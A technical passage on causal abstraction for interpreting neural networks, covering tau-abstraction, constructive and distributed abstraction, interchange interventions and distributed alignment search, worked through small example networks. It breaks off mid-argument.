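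Interventions that do have a high-level effect can have the same problem. From the same starting point, setting $V$ to 1 and $M$ to 2 counts as $K \leftarrow 1$, and so does setting $V$ to $\sqrt{2}$ and $M$ to 1, but the first doubles the potential energy and the second doesn't change it.

Beckers and Halpern keep the energy description by restricting the low-level interventions to the null intervention and those that set velocity, height and mass all at once, which count as setting both energies. With this restriction the high-level model is a τ-abstraction, and they call it "sensible and useful". We learn rather little from this abstraction, however, because an intervention that sets every variable leaves nothing for either model to predict.

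### Variables that move together

Restrictions may also be necessary at the high level. One example is a picture of 100 × 100 pixels, each black or white, with a high-level model that has two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half ($UH$) and the number in the left half ($LH$). The halves share a quadrant of 2,500 pixels.

Suppose we want to set $UH$ to 2,500 and leave $LH$ free. Fixing $UH$ requires fixing every pixel in the upper half, including the shared quadrant. If that quadrant has 1,000 black pixels, $LH$ can only be between 1,000 and 3,500, even though $LH$ can be anything from 0 to 5,000 across all pictures with $UH = 2{,}500$. So no low-level intervention counts as $UH \leftarrow 2{,}500$. Fixing all the pixels in both halves does set $UH$ and $LH$ together, and Beckers and Halpern allow those joint interventions, which gives a τ-abstraction but not a strong one.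 The high-level states must exclude impossible pairs such as $UH = 5{,}000$, $LH = 0$, because otherwise $\tau$ is not surjective. Replacing the two variables with a single count over the L-shaped region gives a strong τ-abstraction.

The ideal gas law raises a similar difficulty. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) doubt that it makes sense to talk about changing a gas's temperature while holding its pressure and volume constant. In a network, the pixel problem would arise if a researcher computed two high-level variables from overlapping sets of neurons. A patch to one variable would then constrain the other. An alignment avoids this by giving each variable its own neurons.

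### Unaligned neurons

Two allowed interventions that count as the same high-level intervention must lead to the same high-level state on every input, because the right-hand side of the equation is the same for both. The energy example follows from this. In Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern's running example, a model of El Niño, one variable summarises the wind over the Pacific. Many wind fields give the same value of that variable, so they must all have the same effect on the summary of sea temperature. If the null intervention is itself allowed, any intervention that counts as the null intervention must leave every high-level variable unchanged.

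The state map does not depend on unaligned neurons, so fixing one leaves every high-level state possible and counts as no intervention at the high level. A strong τ-abstraction therefore requires that unaligned neurons have no effect on any high-level variable, whatever values they take and whatever else is set at the same time. An algorithm with a handful of variables leaves most neurons unaligned, but very few neurons in a working network are likely to meet this requirement.

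The example network shows how far apart the two requirements can be. Setting $L_S$ to any value $s$ gives the output $s + c$ in both models, so all 64 ordered pairs of base and source pass. But on base $(1,0,1)$, patching $L_T$ with the value 3 from source $(1,1,1)$ moves the output from 2 to 3, while the algorithm, in which nothing has happened, still gives 2. Setting $R$ to 0 has the same effect. (Writing a 5 into $L_T$ would move the output to 5, but 5 is outside the range given for $L_T$, so in this causal model it is not an intervention. With real activations, the choice of ranges is another decision that the researcher has to make.)

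There are 720 interventions on the four units, including the null intervention and all combinations. The smaller algorithm gives the right high-level state on all eight inputs for 644 of them, but 640 of these set $o$ directly. Of the 80 that let the network compute its own output, the algorithm is right on all eight inputs for only four: the null intervention and the three settings of $L_S$.

An example in Geiger and colleagues has the same feature. Their network computes the maximum of two positive numbers from three hidden units,

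$$Y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad Y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad Y_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and the output is half their sum. The high-level algorithm checks which input is larger and returns it. $Y_3$ goes into the set of "forgotten" variables. With inputs 3 and 1 the hidden units are 2, 0 and 4, and the output is 3. Setting $Y_3$ to 0 changes the output to 1. Geiger and colleagues derive the intervention map by the same rule as Beckers and Halpern, so this intervention counts as doing nothing, and the algorithm still returns 3. They present the algorithm as an abstraction of the network, and they describe forgetting a variable as essentially guaranteeing that the remaining causal relations are insensitive to it. This is right as long as nobody sets $Y_3$. Read literally, their definition does not exclude that intervention.

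Even an aligned neuron can cause the problem if $\tau$ combines it with others. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the low-level variables $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are independent and binary, and $\tau$ maps them to $X_1 \lor X_3$ and $X_2 \lor X_3$. Setting $X_3$ to 0 leaves all four high-level states possible, so it counts as no intervention at the high level. But if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both 0 and $X_3$ was 1, it changes the high-level state from $(1,1)$ to $(0,0)$. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) gives a version with a sum. Setting one of two independent terms leaves the sum free to take any value but still shifts it, so no τ-abstraction exists if those interventions are allowed. This could easily happen when somebody patches just one neuron in a network whose variables are spread over many.

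### Restricting the list

The usual solution is to leave such interventions off the list, which Xia and Bareinboim explicitly defend. They group the low-level variables into clusters, one for each high-level variable, and allow an intervention only if it sets whole clusters. Every such intervention has a well-defined counterpart, and together they cover every possible high-level intervention. They call the remaining cases with a counterpart "contrived" and consider omitting them inconsequential. If the restriction does not suit an application, they suggest revising the clusters.

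This is reasonable when the goal is to answer questions posed in the high-level model, which is the intended use. It seems less convincing for explaining a network. Patching $L_T$ is the same operation as patching $L_S$, one neuron over, so it is not contrived. Covering all the high-level interventions also does not cover everything somebody might do to the network.

The restriction also affects what "strong" means. Xia and Bareinboim's restatement of strong τ-abstraction requires a τ-abstraction whose list of high-level interventions is complete. The smaller algorithm satisfies this, since the 36 ways of setting $L_S$, $o$, both or neither correspond to all 36 interventions on $S$ and $O$. It does not satisfy Beckers and Halpern's original definition, which also requires the low-level list to be complete.

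Work on neural networks mostly restricts the list of interventions without argument. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines abstraction over every low-level input and every low-level intervention, then tests it with interchange interventions on the aligned parts. A single mismatch in this test is a counterexample, but finding none doesn't prove abstraction, since the definition also covers neurons that the test never sets. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, builds the narrower test into the definition and counts an algorithm as an abstraction if each interchange intervention gives the same output as its aligned counterpart in the network. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) defines both a strongest sense of abstraction and a weaker one that requires agreement only for a restricted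 class of states.

Sutter and colleagues restrict the list for a practical reason, which is that the full sets of interventions may be hard to analyse. Their *input-restricted* version allows only values that the network produces on some input, possibly under other interventions of the same kind, and they report that practitioners typically use something similar. This restriction on values does not rule out interventions on unaligned neurons. The value 3 for $L_T$ comes from an ordinary input, so $L_T \leftarrow 3$ is still on the list. Their experiments exclude it by also restricting location, replacing only activations aligned with the algorithm's intermediate variables.

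Xia and Bareinboim's other suggestion, to revise the clusters, works very well for the example network. Combine $R$ and $L_T$ into one high-level variable $D = L_T - R$, which ranges from −2 to 3, and use the algorithm

$$S = a + b, \qquad D = c, \qquad O = S + D.$$

Setting $R$ and $L_T$ together now counts as setting $D$, and the output is $L_S + L_T - R$, as the algorithm predicts. Setting $L_T$ alone to 3 restricts $D$ to values from 1 to 3 without fixing it, so this intervention has no counterpart in the algorithm. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern would call it a partial intervention on a high-level variable. Of the 720 interventions, 468 have counterparts, and the network and the algorithm agree on all of them. This algorithm is a strong τ-abstraction of the network, and the rule, rather than the researcher, excludes the other 252 interventions. The algorithm also explains why the smaller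 one passed every patch of $L_S$. The network recovers $c$ by subtracting $R$ from $L_T$, and patching $L_S$ does not affect that subtraction.

### What a patch supports under a declared list

Often no such regrouping is available, so a researcher has to work with a restricted list, and it matters when that list is drawn up. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a conversation in which one scientist predicts the effect of an intervention and another tries to carry out that intervention. Whenever the result differs from the prediction, the first scientist replies that the action was not the intervention she meant. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if a model's own definition of intervention determines which actions count, then no experiment can refute any causal model that fits the observational data.

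A τ-abstraction blocks part of this manoeuvre, because $\omega_\tau$ determines which high-level intervention each patch corresponds to before anyone runs it. A researcher can still delete failed patches from the list of allowed interventions. If only the null intervention remained, any algorithm whose variables have the right values in ordinary runs would qualify. The list should therefore be fixed before any patches are run, and it should include the null intervention. Otherwise, the high-level context paired with an input need not match what the network does on that input without a patch. In the example with $X_3$, Beckers and Halpern obtain a τ-abstraction by allowing only interventions that include $X_3 \leftarrow 0$. The resulting high-level model is correct, but it describes the system only when $X_3$ is held at 0.

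When the list of interventions includes the null intervention and all settings of $L_S$ and $o$, the smaller algorithm is a τ-abstraction of the example network. This supports counterfactual claims about a single input, which an exact transformation could not support. For example, on input $(1,0,1)$ the output is 2, but it would have been 1 if $L_S$ had been 0, and 3 if $L_S$ had been 2. These claims hold because the same high-level context must match every run on that input. In a network too large to test exhaustively, matching patches are evidence for such claims but do not prove them.

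The claims cover only the interventions on the list, in which $L_S$ changes and every other unit except $o$ follows its own equation. They do not imply that $L_S$ is the only place where the network stores $a + b$ ($R$ stores it too), and they do not predict the effect of ablating $L_T$ or of patching $L_S$ and $R$ together. Patching $L_S$ and $R$ together changes both copies of the sum by the same amount, so the changes cancel and the output stays the same.

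## Constructive abstraction

*Constructive abstraction* requires each high-level variable to have a separate group of neurons. Tau-abstraction determines which high-level intervention a patch counts as, but it doesn't specify where in the network each high-level variable is, and its state map may compute two variables from the same neurons.

Agreement under interventions does not guarantee that each high-level variable has its own separate set of units. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) shows this with a two-variable example. Suppose a network stores two binary concepts, $A$ and $B$, in the units $Y_1 = A \oplus B$ and $Y_2 = B$, where $\oplus$ is XOR. A state map can recover both concepts, since $A = Y_1 \oplus Y_2$, and with a suitable intervention map the high-level model is an exact transformation of the network. But setting $A$ to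 0 without changing $B$ means copying the current value of $Y_2$ into $Y_1$, which is not a patch with a fixed value. We also can't assign $A$ and $B$ separate units, because recovering $A$ requires both $Y_1$ and $Y_2$.

### Alignments

An *alignment* partitions the neurons into a nonempty group $\Pi_X$ for each high-level variable $X$ and a possibly empty group of unaligned neurons. Each $\Pi_X$ has a map $\pi_X$ from its joint activations to the values of $X$, and at least one activation pattern must map to each value.

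These maps give the state map. If $v$ is a state of the network and $v_{\Pi_X}$ is the part of it that belongs to the group $\Pi_X$, then

$$\tau(v) = \big(\pi_X(v_{\Pi_X})\big)_{X}.$$

They also determine what it means to patch whole groups. For any set $A$ of high-level variables,

$$\omega\big(\Pi_X \leftarrow z_X \text{ for all } X \in A\big) = \big(X \leftarrow \pi_X(z_X) \text{ for all } X \in A\big).$$

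The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network if, under these maps, the two reach the same high-level state for every input, every set $A$ and every choice of activations $z_X$. The set $A$ can contain several variables, so the definition covers joint patches as well as single ones.

Because the groups don't overlap, an intervention can set each high-level variable without constraining the others. This was impossible in the pixel picture, where the halves overlapped.

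The earlier voting example satisfies the definition, and Lorenz and Tull work it out as an alignment. Their high-level model has variables for the number of yes votes in each group and a binary variable for whether the proposition wins, which is 1 if the total is above 49. The result depends only on how many members of each group vote yes, so the high-level model can leave out who voted yes and still determine the result.

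### Three operations

Geiger and colleagues show in their journal paper that every alignment breaks down into three operations:

1. *Marginalisation* removes the unaligned neurons and connects whatever fed them directly to whatever they fed.
2. *Variable merge* turns each remaining group into one variable, whose value is the full list of the group's activations.
3. *Value merge* replaces these lists with the values that the maps $\pi_X$ assign to them, so that many patterns of activation can become one value.

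Marginalisation removes a variable from a causal model but keeps its influence on the remaining variables. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2024) gives an example in which smoking and air pollution both cause tar deposits, and tar deposits cause both lung cancer and shortness of breath. Without the tar variable, each cause needs an arrow to each effect. The model also needs a link between the two effects, because variation in tar that the two causes don't explain still affects both. A network with fixed weights has no such unexplained variation, so it needs only the arrows from causes to effects.

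One could instead merge tar with a neighbouring variable, but merging it with smoking makes it impossible to intervene on smoking and pollution independently, and merging it with lung cancer makes lung cancer appear to cause shortness of breath. Merging can also create loops. For example, if one high-level variable contains neurons from a network's first and third layers and another contains the second layer, each may depend on the other.

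Value merge is safe when the merged values all have the same effects. Geiger and colleagues cite an example from philosophy of a bird trained to peck at anything red. A model of the bird can merge crimson and scarlet into "red", since the bird pecks at both.

They illustrate all three operations with the previous section's network, which finds the maximum of two positive numbers. Its output $Z$ is half the sum of $Y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, $Y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ and $Y_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$.

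Marginalising $Y_3$ replaces it with $x_1 + x_2$, so the output becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(Y_1 + Y_2 + x_1 + x_2)$. Variable merge then combines $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ into a single variable $Y^*$ whose value is the pair $(Y_1, Y_2)$. Finally, value merge reduces this pair to one bit that records whether $x_1 \geq x_2$. (The printed rule for the bit is $Y_1 \geq 0$, which is true of every ReLU output. The rule that gives the intended result is $Y_2 = 0$.) The final algorithm is

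$$Y^* = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_1 \geq x_2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad Z = Y^* x_1 + (1 - Y^*)\, x_2.$$

Geiger and colleagues present this as a constructive abstraction of the network. It gives the right answer on every input, and the first two steps cause no trouble as long as nobody sets $Y_3$. But the value merge fails under patching. Take the base input $(1, 4)$ and patch $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ together:

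| Source of the patch | $(Y_1, Y_2)$ | $Y_3$ | Network's output | Algorithm's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | $(0, 3)$ | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| $(3, 1)$ | $(2, 0)$ | 5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| $(4, 1)$ | $(3, 0)$ | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Both patches count as setting $Y^*$ to 1, but they give different outputs on the same input, so no equation for $Z$ in terms of the bit and the two inputs could produce both outputs.

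If we instead merge the pairs by their sum, the merged variable is the distance $D = |x_1 - x_2|$, and the output $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 + D)$ correctly predicts both patched runs. So the network finds the maximum by adding half the distance between the two numbers to their midpoint, rather than by comparing them and selecting the larger one. Both algorithms compute the same function, so only interventions can distinguish them.

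Geiger and colleagues recognise that the three operations need not produce an abstraction, and they give a simpler example of failure. If $Y = X + 2$, where $X$ is either 0 or 1, and we merge the two values of $X$, then nothing in the high-level model determines whether $Y$ is 2 or 3. They leave the exact conditions for success to future work.

### Four versions of the definition

The version of constructive abstraction defined above, with interventions that set whole groups, is recent. Beckers and Halpern introduced the relation in 2019 as a strong τ-abstraction whose state map splits into a separate map for each group. Each of these maps is *total*, meaning that it assigns a value to every pattern of activations in range. Because the abstraction is strong, the models must agree on every low-level intervention that has a counterpart under the derived rule, including some that set unaligned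 neurons or only part of a group.

Beckers and Halpern list the averaging example, where the high-level model keeps only the mean of several real-valued causes, as a constructive abstraction. This holds only if interventions on part of a group are excluded. Under their own rule, setting just one of the causes counts as doing nothing, which is the same problem as with setting one term of a sum.

They also conjecture that, perhaps under minor technical conditions, every strong τ-abstraction is constructive. If so, strong τ-abstraction would guarantee the separate groups, with at most minor extra conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) repeats the conjecture and describes strong τ-abstraction as a relaxation of the constructive kind. Having a low-level counterpart for every high-level intervention doesn't guarantee separate groups. In the earlier example with $X_1 \lor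 X_3$ and $X_2 \lor X_3$, every high-level intervention has one, but both high-level variables depend on $X_3$. The abstraction fails there because setting $X_3$ alone counts as doing nothing at the high level, so any proof of the conjecture would have to use agreement between the two models on interventions of this kind.

In the 2025 journal paper, Geiger and colleagues define constructive abstraction as an exact transformation, in their non-probabilistic sense, under the maps that an alignment induces. They derive $\omega$ by Beckers and Halpern's rule but let the maps $\pi_X$ be *partial*, so some activation patterns correspond to no high-level value. If an intervention takes the network to a state with no high-level counterpart, the required equation counts as false.

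Lorenz and Tull (2026) use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes compose. For each set $A$ of high-level variables, they treat "set the variables in $A$" as a single operation that takes the new values as extra inputs. The alignment matches this operation with setting the corresponding groups of neurons, and the results must be equal as functions. They call this an "entirely structural notion". The condition does not mention particular values, and supplying them gives the usual statement about specific interventions. An algorithm with three variables besides its inputs must satisfy eight such equations, one for each subset of those three variables.

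Lorenz and Tull also define a stronger, *mechanism-level* version that matches each high-level equation with a piece of the low-level model, in addition to matching the results of interventions. They say that, once an error is fixed, the definition in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* corresponds to this version.

Zaghw and colleagues return to specific values but allow only interventions on complete groups. Their version and Lorenz and Tull's therefore never set an unaligned neuron. This makes a difference for two algorithms from the previous section, the smaller one with $O = S + c$ and the regrouped one with $D = L_T - R$ and $O = S + D$:

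| Version | Maps from activations | Interventions that must agree | $O = S + c$ | $O = S + D$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beckers and Halpern | total | all with a counterpart under the derived rule | fails | passes |
| Geiger and colleagues (2025) | partial | all with a counterpart under the derived rule | fails, read literally | passes |
| Lorenz and Tull | total | setting any collection of whole groups | passes | passes |
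| Zaghw and colleagues | total | setting any collection of whole groups | passes | passes |

A paper that reports a constructive abstraction should state whether its definition covers unaligned neurons. Most patching experiments never intervene on those neurons, so they fit the two 2026 versions of the definition better than the original.

Schooltink and Zennaro prove that constructive abstraction is equivalent to *α-abstraction*, another framework built from a grouping of variables and a map for each group. The equivalence assumes that every possible state of the low-level model occurs in some context. Neural networks generally violate this assumption. In the example network, the four units have 288 joint states, but the eight inputs produce only six of them.

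### Building the maps from real runs

For a trained network, nobody knows in advance which activation pattern stands for which value of $X$. Geiger and colleagues give a way to construct the maps from data. The researcher chooses the groups of neurons and the map for the inputs, and the rest follows:

1. Run the network on an input and record the activations of the group $\Pi_X$.
2. Run the algorithm on the corresponding input and record the value of $X$.
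3. Let $\pi_X$ send those activations to that value.
4. Repeat for every input, and leave $\pi_X$ undefined for any pattern that never came up.

This can fail to define a map. Suppose we align $S$ with $L_T$ in the example network. On input $(1,1,0)$, $L_T$ and $S$ are both 2. On input $(1,0,1)$, $L_T$ is again 2 but $S$ is 1, so $\pi_S(2)$ would have to be both 2 and 1. Geiger and colleagues point out that the abstraction then doesn't hold for that alignment, because the neurons don't carry enough information to determine the variable.

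Finding no conflict is much weaker evidence. If every input produces a different pattern of activations, as can easily happen with real-valued neurons, the construction gives a well-defined map for any algorithm, so all the evidence has to come from the interventions.

Because $\pi_X$ is defined only on values from real runs, interchange interventions are the only patches with a high-level counterpart. Lorenz and Tull's interchange abstraction is based on this restriction. Suppose that $L_S$ could hold any real number and that the output had an extra term $100 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(L_S - 2)$. On real inputs $L_S$ is never above 2, so the term is always zero and every swap of $L_S$ gives the same result as before. But setting $L_S$ to 3 would give $103 + c$. The algorithm has no counterpart for that patch, so a match on every swap guarantees nothing about the effect of amplifying an activation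 beyond its normal range.

### A network built to match its algorithm

Geiger and colleagues check the definition exhaustively on a network with handcrafted weights. Its task is *hierarchical equality*. The input is two pairs of shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon, and the answer is True if both pairs match or both don't. For example, (triangle, square, triangle, square) gives True and (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) gives False. The algorithm has two intermediate variables:

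$$Y_1 = [x_1 = x_2], \qquad Y_2 = [x_3 = x_4], \qquad Z = [Y_1 = Y_2],$$

where the brackets mean True if the equation inside holds and False otherwise.

Two neurons with randomly chosen activation values encode each shape, so the network has eight input neurons. The alignment assigns the first four neurons of the first hidden layer to $Y_1$ and the other four to $Y_2$. It aligns the two output neurons with $Z$, which is True if the neuron for True is more active than the one for False. It leaves all later hidden neurons unaligned. Geiger and colleagues use the construction above for $\pi_{Y_1}$ and $\pi_{Y_2}$.

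The weights make the network compute, in outline,

$$|p - q| - (1 - \varepsilon)(p + q),$$

where $p$ and $q$ measure how different the shapes in each pair are and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. If exactly one pair matches, this is positive. If neither matches, it is negative provided that $\varepsilon$ is small enough, and if both match it is zero. A triangle differs from a square by a different amount than from a pentagon, so $p$ has several nonzero values, but they all have the same effect on the answer. This is why the value merge works here, although it failed for the maximum network.

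There are $3^4 = 81$ inputs, few enough to test everything:

| Type of intervention | Number of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Inputs without a patch | 81 |
| $Y_1$ or $Y_2$ patched from one source | $81^2 = 6{,}561$ for each variable |
| $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ patched from two sources | $81^3 = 531{,}441$ |

The network and the algorithm agree in every case. For example, with base (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), the answer is False. Patching the neurons for $Y_1$ from (square, triangle, triangle, triangle) makes the first pair count as unequal, like the second, so both models output True.

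The set with two sources is by far the largest. In general, patching $k$ variables from separate sources over $N$ inputs takes $N^{k+1}$ runs. With 1,000 examples, as in the 2021 language experiments, patching two variables would take a billion runs for every choice of locations. Geiger and colleagues also note that the weights of a network trained on the equality task don't show whether it implements the algorithm. For such a network, the search has to include changes of coordinates.

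### Two variables that pass separately

The example network shows why these joint patches matter. In the full algorithm, $T = S + c$ and $O = T$, while the network outputs $L_T + L_S - R$. Each single-source test has $8 \times 8 = 64$ ordered pairs of base and source.

| Patch | Correct output | Correct values of $S$, $T$ and $O$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $L_S$ | 64 of 64 | 24 of 64 |
| $L_T$ | 64 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
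| $L_S$ and $L_T$, same source | 24 of 64 | 24 of 64 |
| $L_S$ and $L_T$, two sources | 192 of 512 | 192 of 512 |

Patching one variable at a time and checking only outputs gives 128 successes out of 128. But after the patch to $L_S$, $L_T$ matches $T$ in only 24 of 64 cases, and the joint patch gives the correct output in only the same 24. In these pairs, base and source have the same $a + b$, so the patch leaves $L_S$ unchanged. The joint test fails in every pair where the patch changes $L_S$.

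With base $(1,0,1)$ and source $(1,1,0)$, the joint patch sets $L_S$ and $L_T$ to 2, while $R$ stays at 1. The network outputs $2 + 2 - 1 = 3$, but the algorithm outputs 2. In the algorithm, $S$ affects the output only through $T$, so fixing $T$ makes $S$ irrelevant. In the network, $L_S$ feeds the output directly, and its effect is added to that of $L_T$. Patching one unit at a time cannot reveal this difference from the output alone.

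Three of Lorenz and Tull's eight equations for $S$, $T$ and $O$ fail, namely those for setting $S$ alone, $S$ with $T$, and $S$ with $O$. The full algorithm is therefore not a constructive abstraction of the network under any of the four versions. However, the smaller algorithm with only $S$ as an intermediate variable, where $O = S + c$, passes every patch of $L_S$. The one with only $T$, where $T = a + b + c$ and $O = T$, passes every patch of $L_T$. Both smaller algorithms are constructive abstractions in the sense that excludes unaligned neurons.

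The three operations also show which algorithm would fit both variables at once. Marginalising $R$ replaces it with $a + b$ in the equation for the output, and the other variables keep their equations:

$$S = a + b, \qquad T = a + b + c, \qquad O = T + S - (a + b).$$

This satisfies all eight equations. The network adds the three numbers in a strange way, since it adds $a + b$ a second time and then subtracts it.

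In 2021, Geiger and colleagues accepted separate patches of the partial sum and the third digit as sufficient for their own adding network, on the grounds that "there are no other interventions" on the algorithm to test. Setting both at once is another intervention, though, and it can fail even when neither variable feeds the other. Let $L_1$ and $R_1$ both hold $a + b$, let $L_2$ and $R_2$ both hold $c$, and let the output be

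$$o = L_1 + L_2 + (L_1 - R_1)(L_2 - R_2).$$

Patching either $L_1$ or $L_2$ alone leaves one of the brackets at zero, so the output is always correct. Patching both on base $(0,0,0)$ from source $(1,1,1)$ gives $2 + 1 + 2 \times 1 = 5$ instead of 3. The double-source interventions on the equality network would have detected this kind of interaction.

### Roles and connections

If a constructive abstraction holds, it supports two kinds of claim about the aligned neurons. The first is about what they encode. In the 2021 adding example, the location aligned with the partial sum encodes $x + y$. The evidence for this comes from changing the activations and observing the effect, whereas a probe could find the same information in neurons that the network never uses.

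The other concerns how the variables combine. Geiger and colleagues note that the neurons for the partial sum may depend on the third digit $z$, or correlate with it, although the algorithm's partial sum does not. The abstraction then implies that $z$ is not "causally represented" there, meaning that any trace of $z$ in those activations makes no difference to the rest of the algorithm. A method that gives each location a single importance score could not support this claim, because the score doesn't show what information the location contributes or what the network combines it with.

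These claims apply to each group of neurons as a whole. For example, the equality network's abstraction shows that four neurons together play the role of $Y_1$, but it doesn't assign a role to any one of them.

A fully connected network can have an abstraction with very few arrows, which Geiger and colleagues count as an advantage. But a missing arrow means only that there is no net effect under the allowed interventions. In $O = S + c$, the inputs $a$ and $b$ affect the output only through $S$, but in the example network they also affect it through $L_T$ and $R$, and these two effects cancel. Anyone who used the algorithm to decide which connections to remove might delete $R$ as irrelevant, and the network would then add incorrectly.

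## Abstraction after a change of coordinates

Constructive abstraction requires separate neurons for each high-level variable, but training does nothing to keep them separate. A variable can be spread over a whole layer, in neurons that also carry parts of other variables. In that case, no grouping of neurons gives a constructive abstraction, even if the network computes its answer exactly as the algorithm does. The two XOR units in the previous section were a small example.

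One can instead describe the same activations with different variables first, and look for groups among the new variables.

### AND at an angle of 20 degrees

Geiger and colleagues give an example with a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its two hidden units hold the inputs after a rotation by 20°:

$$Y_1 = x_1\cos 20° + x_2 \sin 20°, \qquad Y_2 = -x_1 \sin 20° + x_2\cos 20°.$$

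The output unit undoes the rotation, adds the two recovered numbers and returns 1 if the sum is 2. The proposed algorithm copies the inputs into two variables, $V_1 = x_1$ and $V_2 = x_2$, and returns $V_1 \land V_2$.

Suppose we align $V_1$ with the neuron $Y_1$ and patch that neuron, with base $(1,0)$ and source $(0,1)$. The algorithm predicts $V_1 = 0$ and $V_2 = 0$. We rotate the network's hidden state back by 20° to see which values it now holds.

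| Run | $(Y_1, Y_2)$ | Decoded values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base $(1,0)$ | $(0.94, -0.34)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| Source $(0,1)$ | $(0.34, 0.94)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| Base with $Y_1$ patched | $(0.34, -0.34)$ | $(0.44, -0.20)$ |
| Base with the first rotated coordinate patched | $(0, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ |

Patching the neuron changes both decoded values to incorrect ones, while patching the first coordinate after the rotation gives exactly the predicted state.

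The output is 0 after either patch, so comparing only outputs would not reveal the difference here. Over all 16 ordered pairs of base and source, patching $Y_1$ gives the right output 13 times, mostly because AND is usually 0. It gives the right decoded state only in the four pairs where base and source are the same input. With base $(0,1)$ and source $(1,1)$, the output is wrong too, because the decoded values are $(0.88, 1.32)$, which sum to 2.20 instead of 2. Patching in rotated coordinates gives the right state and output for all 16 pairs.

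### Translating a causal model

A *bijective translation* describes a causal model with new variables and loses no information. It uses a map $\tau$ that pairs each state of the old variables with exactly one state of the new ones. The equation for a new variable $X^*$ is

$$F_{X^*}(v^*) = \text{the } X^* \text{ part of } \tau\big(F(\tau^{-1}(v^*))\big),$$

where $F$ stands for all the old equations together. In words, one converts the new state into old variables, applies the old equations, converts the result and reads off $X^*$. For the AND network, $\tau$ rotates the hidden units back and leaves everything else alone. The new hidden variables are then simply $x_1$ and $x_2$.

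Fixing one new variable usually does not fix any old one. Setting the first rotated coordinate to 0 while keeping the second gives both neurons new values that depend on the second coordinate's current value. This edits the neurons' equations without replacing them with constants. Geiger and colleagues call such edits *interventionals* and identify families of them that behave like ordinary interventions. In these families, edits to different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second edit to the same variable must override the first. If each digit of a number is a new variable, setting the tens digit to 7 qualifies. Reversing the sign of a unit does not, because the second reversal acts on the result of the first and restores the original value.

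For every bijective $\tau$, the interventions on the new variables provably behave well in this sense, and the translated model is an exact transformation of the original. This theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a simple rotation to a bizarre rearrangement of states.

A *distributed interchange intervention* is a patch in the new coordinates:

1. Run the network on the source and convert the chosen layer's activations into the new coordinates.
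2. Do the same for the base.
3. Overwrite the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Convert the result back into activations and let the base run finish.

An algorithm is a *distributed abstraction* of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of the network after a change of coordinates. Sutter and colleagues require this change to be a separate bijection for each layer, so that it cannot move information between layers. We again have to add Beckers and Halpern's condition to their short definition. For every input and every allowed intervention on the new coordinates, running the network and then mapping its state must give the same high-level state as mapping the input and intervention first and then running the algorithm. The state map now applies the change of coordinates and then the map for each group. Experiments usually test the *input-restricted* version,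 in which patches use only values that the network itself produces.

A change of coordinates also helps with the unaligned neurons of the example network, if we let its hidden units take any real value. Setting the unaligned neuron $R$ changed the output $L_S + L_T - R$. Rotating $R$ and $L_T$ by 45° gives the coordinates $(L_T - R)/\sqrt 2$ and $(L_T + R)/\sqrt 2$. Of these two, only the first affects the output. We can therefore align the first with $D$ in the algorithm $O = S + D$ and leave the second unaligned, and setting the unaligned coordinate will not change the output.

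### Distributed alignment search

Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns the rotation from patching, whereas earlier searches had to try groups of neurons one by one. The researcher freezes the network's weights and chooses a layer and the number of rotated dimensions for each high-level variable. DAS then runs distributed interchange interventions, compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch.

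The first test used a network trained on hierarchical equality, the task that the handcrafted network in the previous section solved. The hypothesis was the same algorithm, with the two equalities as intermediate variables. With 16 units in the first hidden layer and eight rotated dimensions for each equality, DAS reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. The best groups of neurons found by exhaustive search reached 60%. The best rotation reached only 57% in the second layer and 50%, which is chance, in the third. A rival algorithm, which stores only the identity of the first object, stayed near 50% everywhere. These accuracies were measured on the same data that was used to train the rotation.

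A follow-up experiment tested whether the dimensions for the first equality actually stored the objects themselves rather than the equality. A second rotation within those dimensions failed to find the first object's identity, with an accuracy of about 51%.

The same check gave a different result for a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. DAS found dimensions for the variable "this word entails that word" with 100% accuracy, but they split almost perfectly (97 to 98%) into one part for each word's identity. BERT had stored the two words there, and the relation between them could be computed later. So a variable can get a perfect score from dimensions that hold only the inputs needed to compute it.

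### With unrestricted maps, any algorithm fits

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of distributed abstraction allows any bijection. Sutter and colleagues prove that this makes it nearly empty. Any algorithm is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

1. There are at most countably many inputs, as with text or digital images.
2. In every layer, different inputs produce different activations. For transformers with random real-valued weights, this is almost surely true.
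3. In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that produces it.
4. The network's neurons can be divided up so that their order of computation matches the algorithm's.
5. The network solves the task.

The AND network shows why so little is needed. Consider an algorithm that first checks whether the inputs are equal, and then returns the first input if they are:

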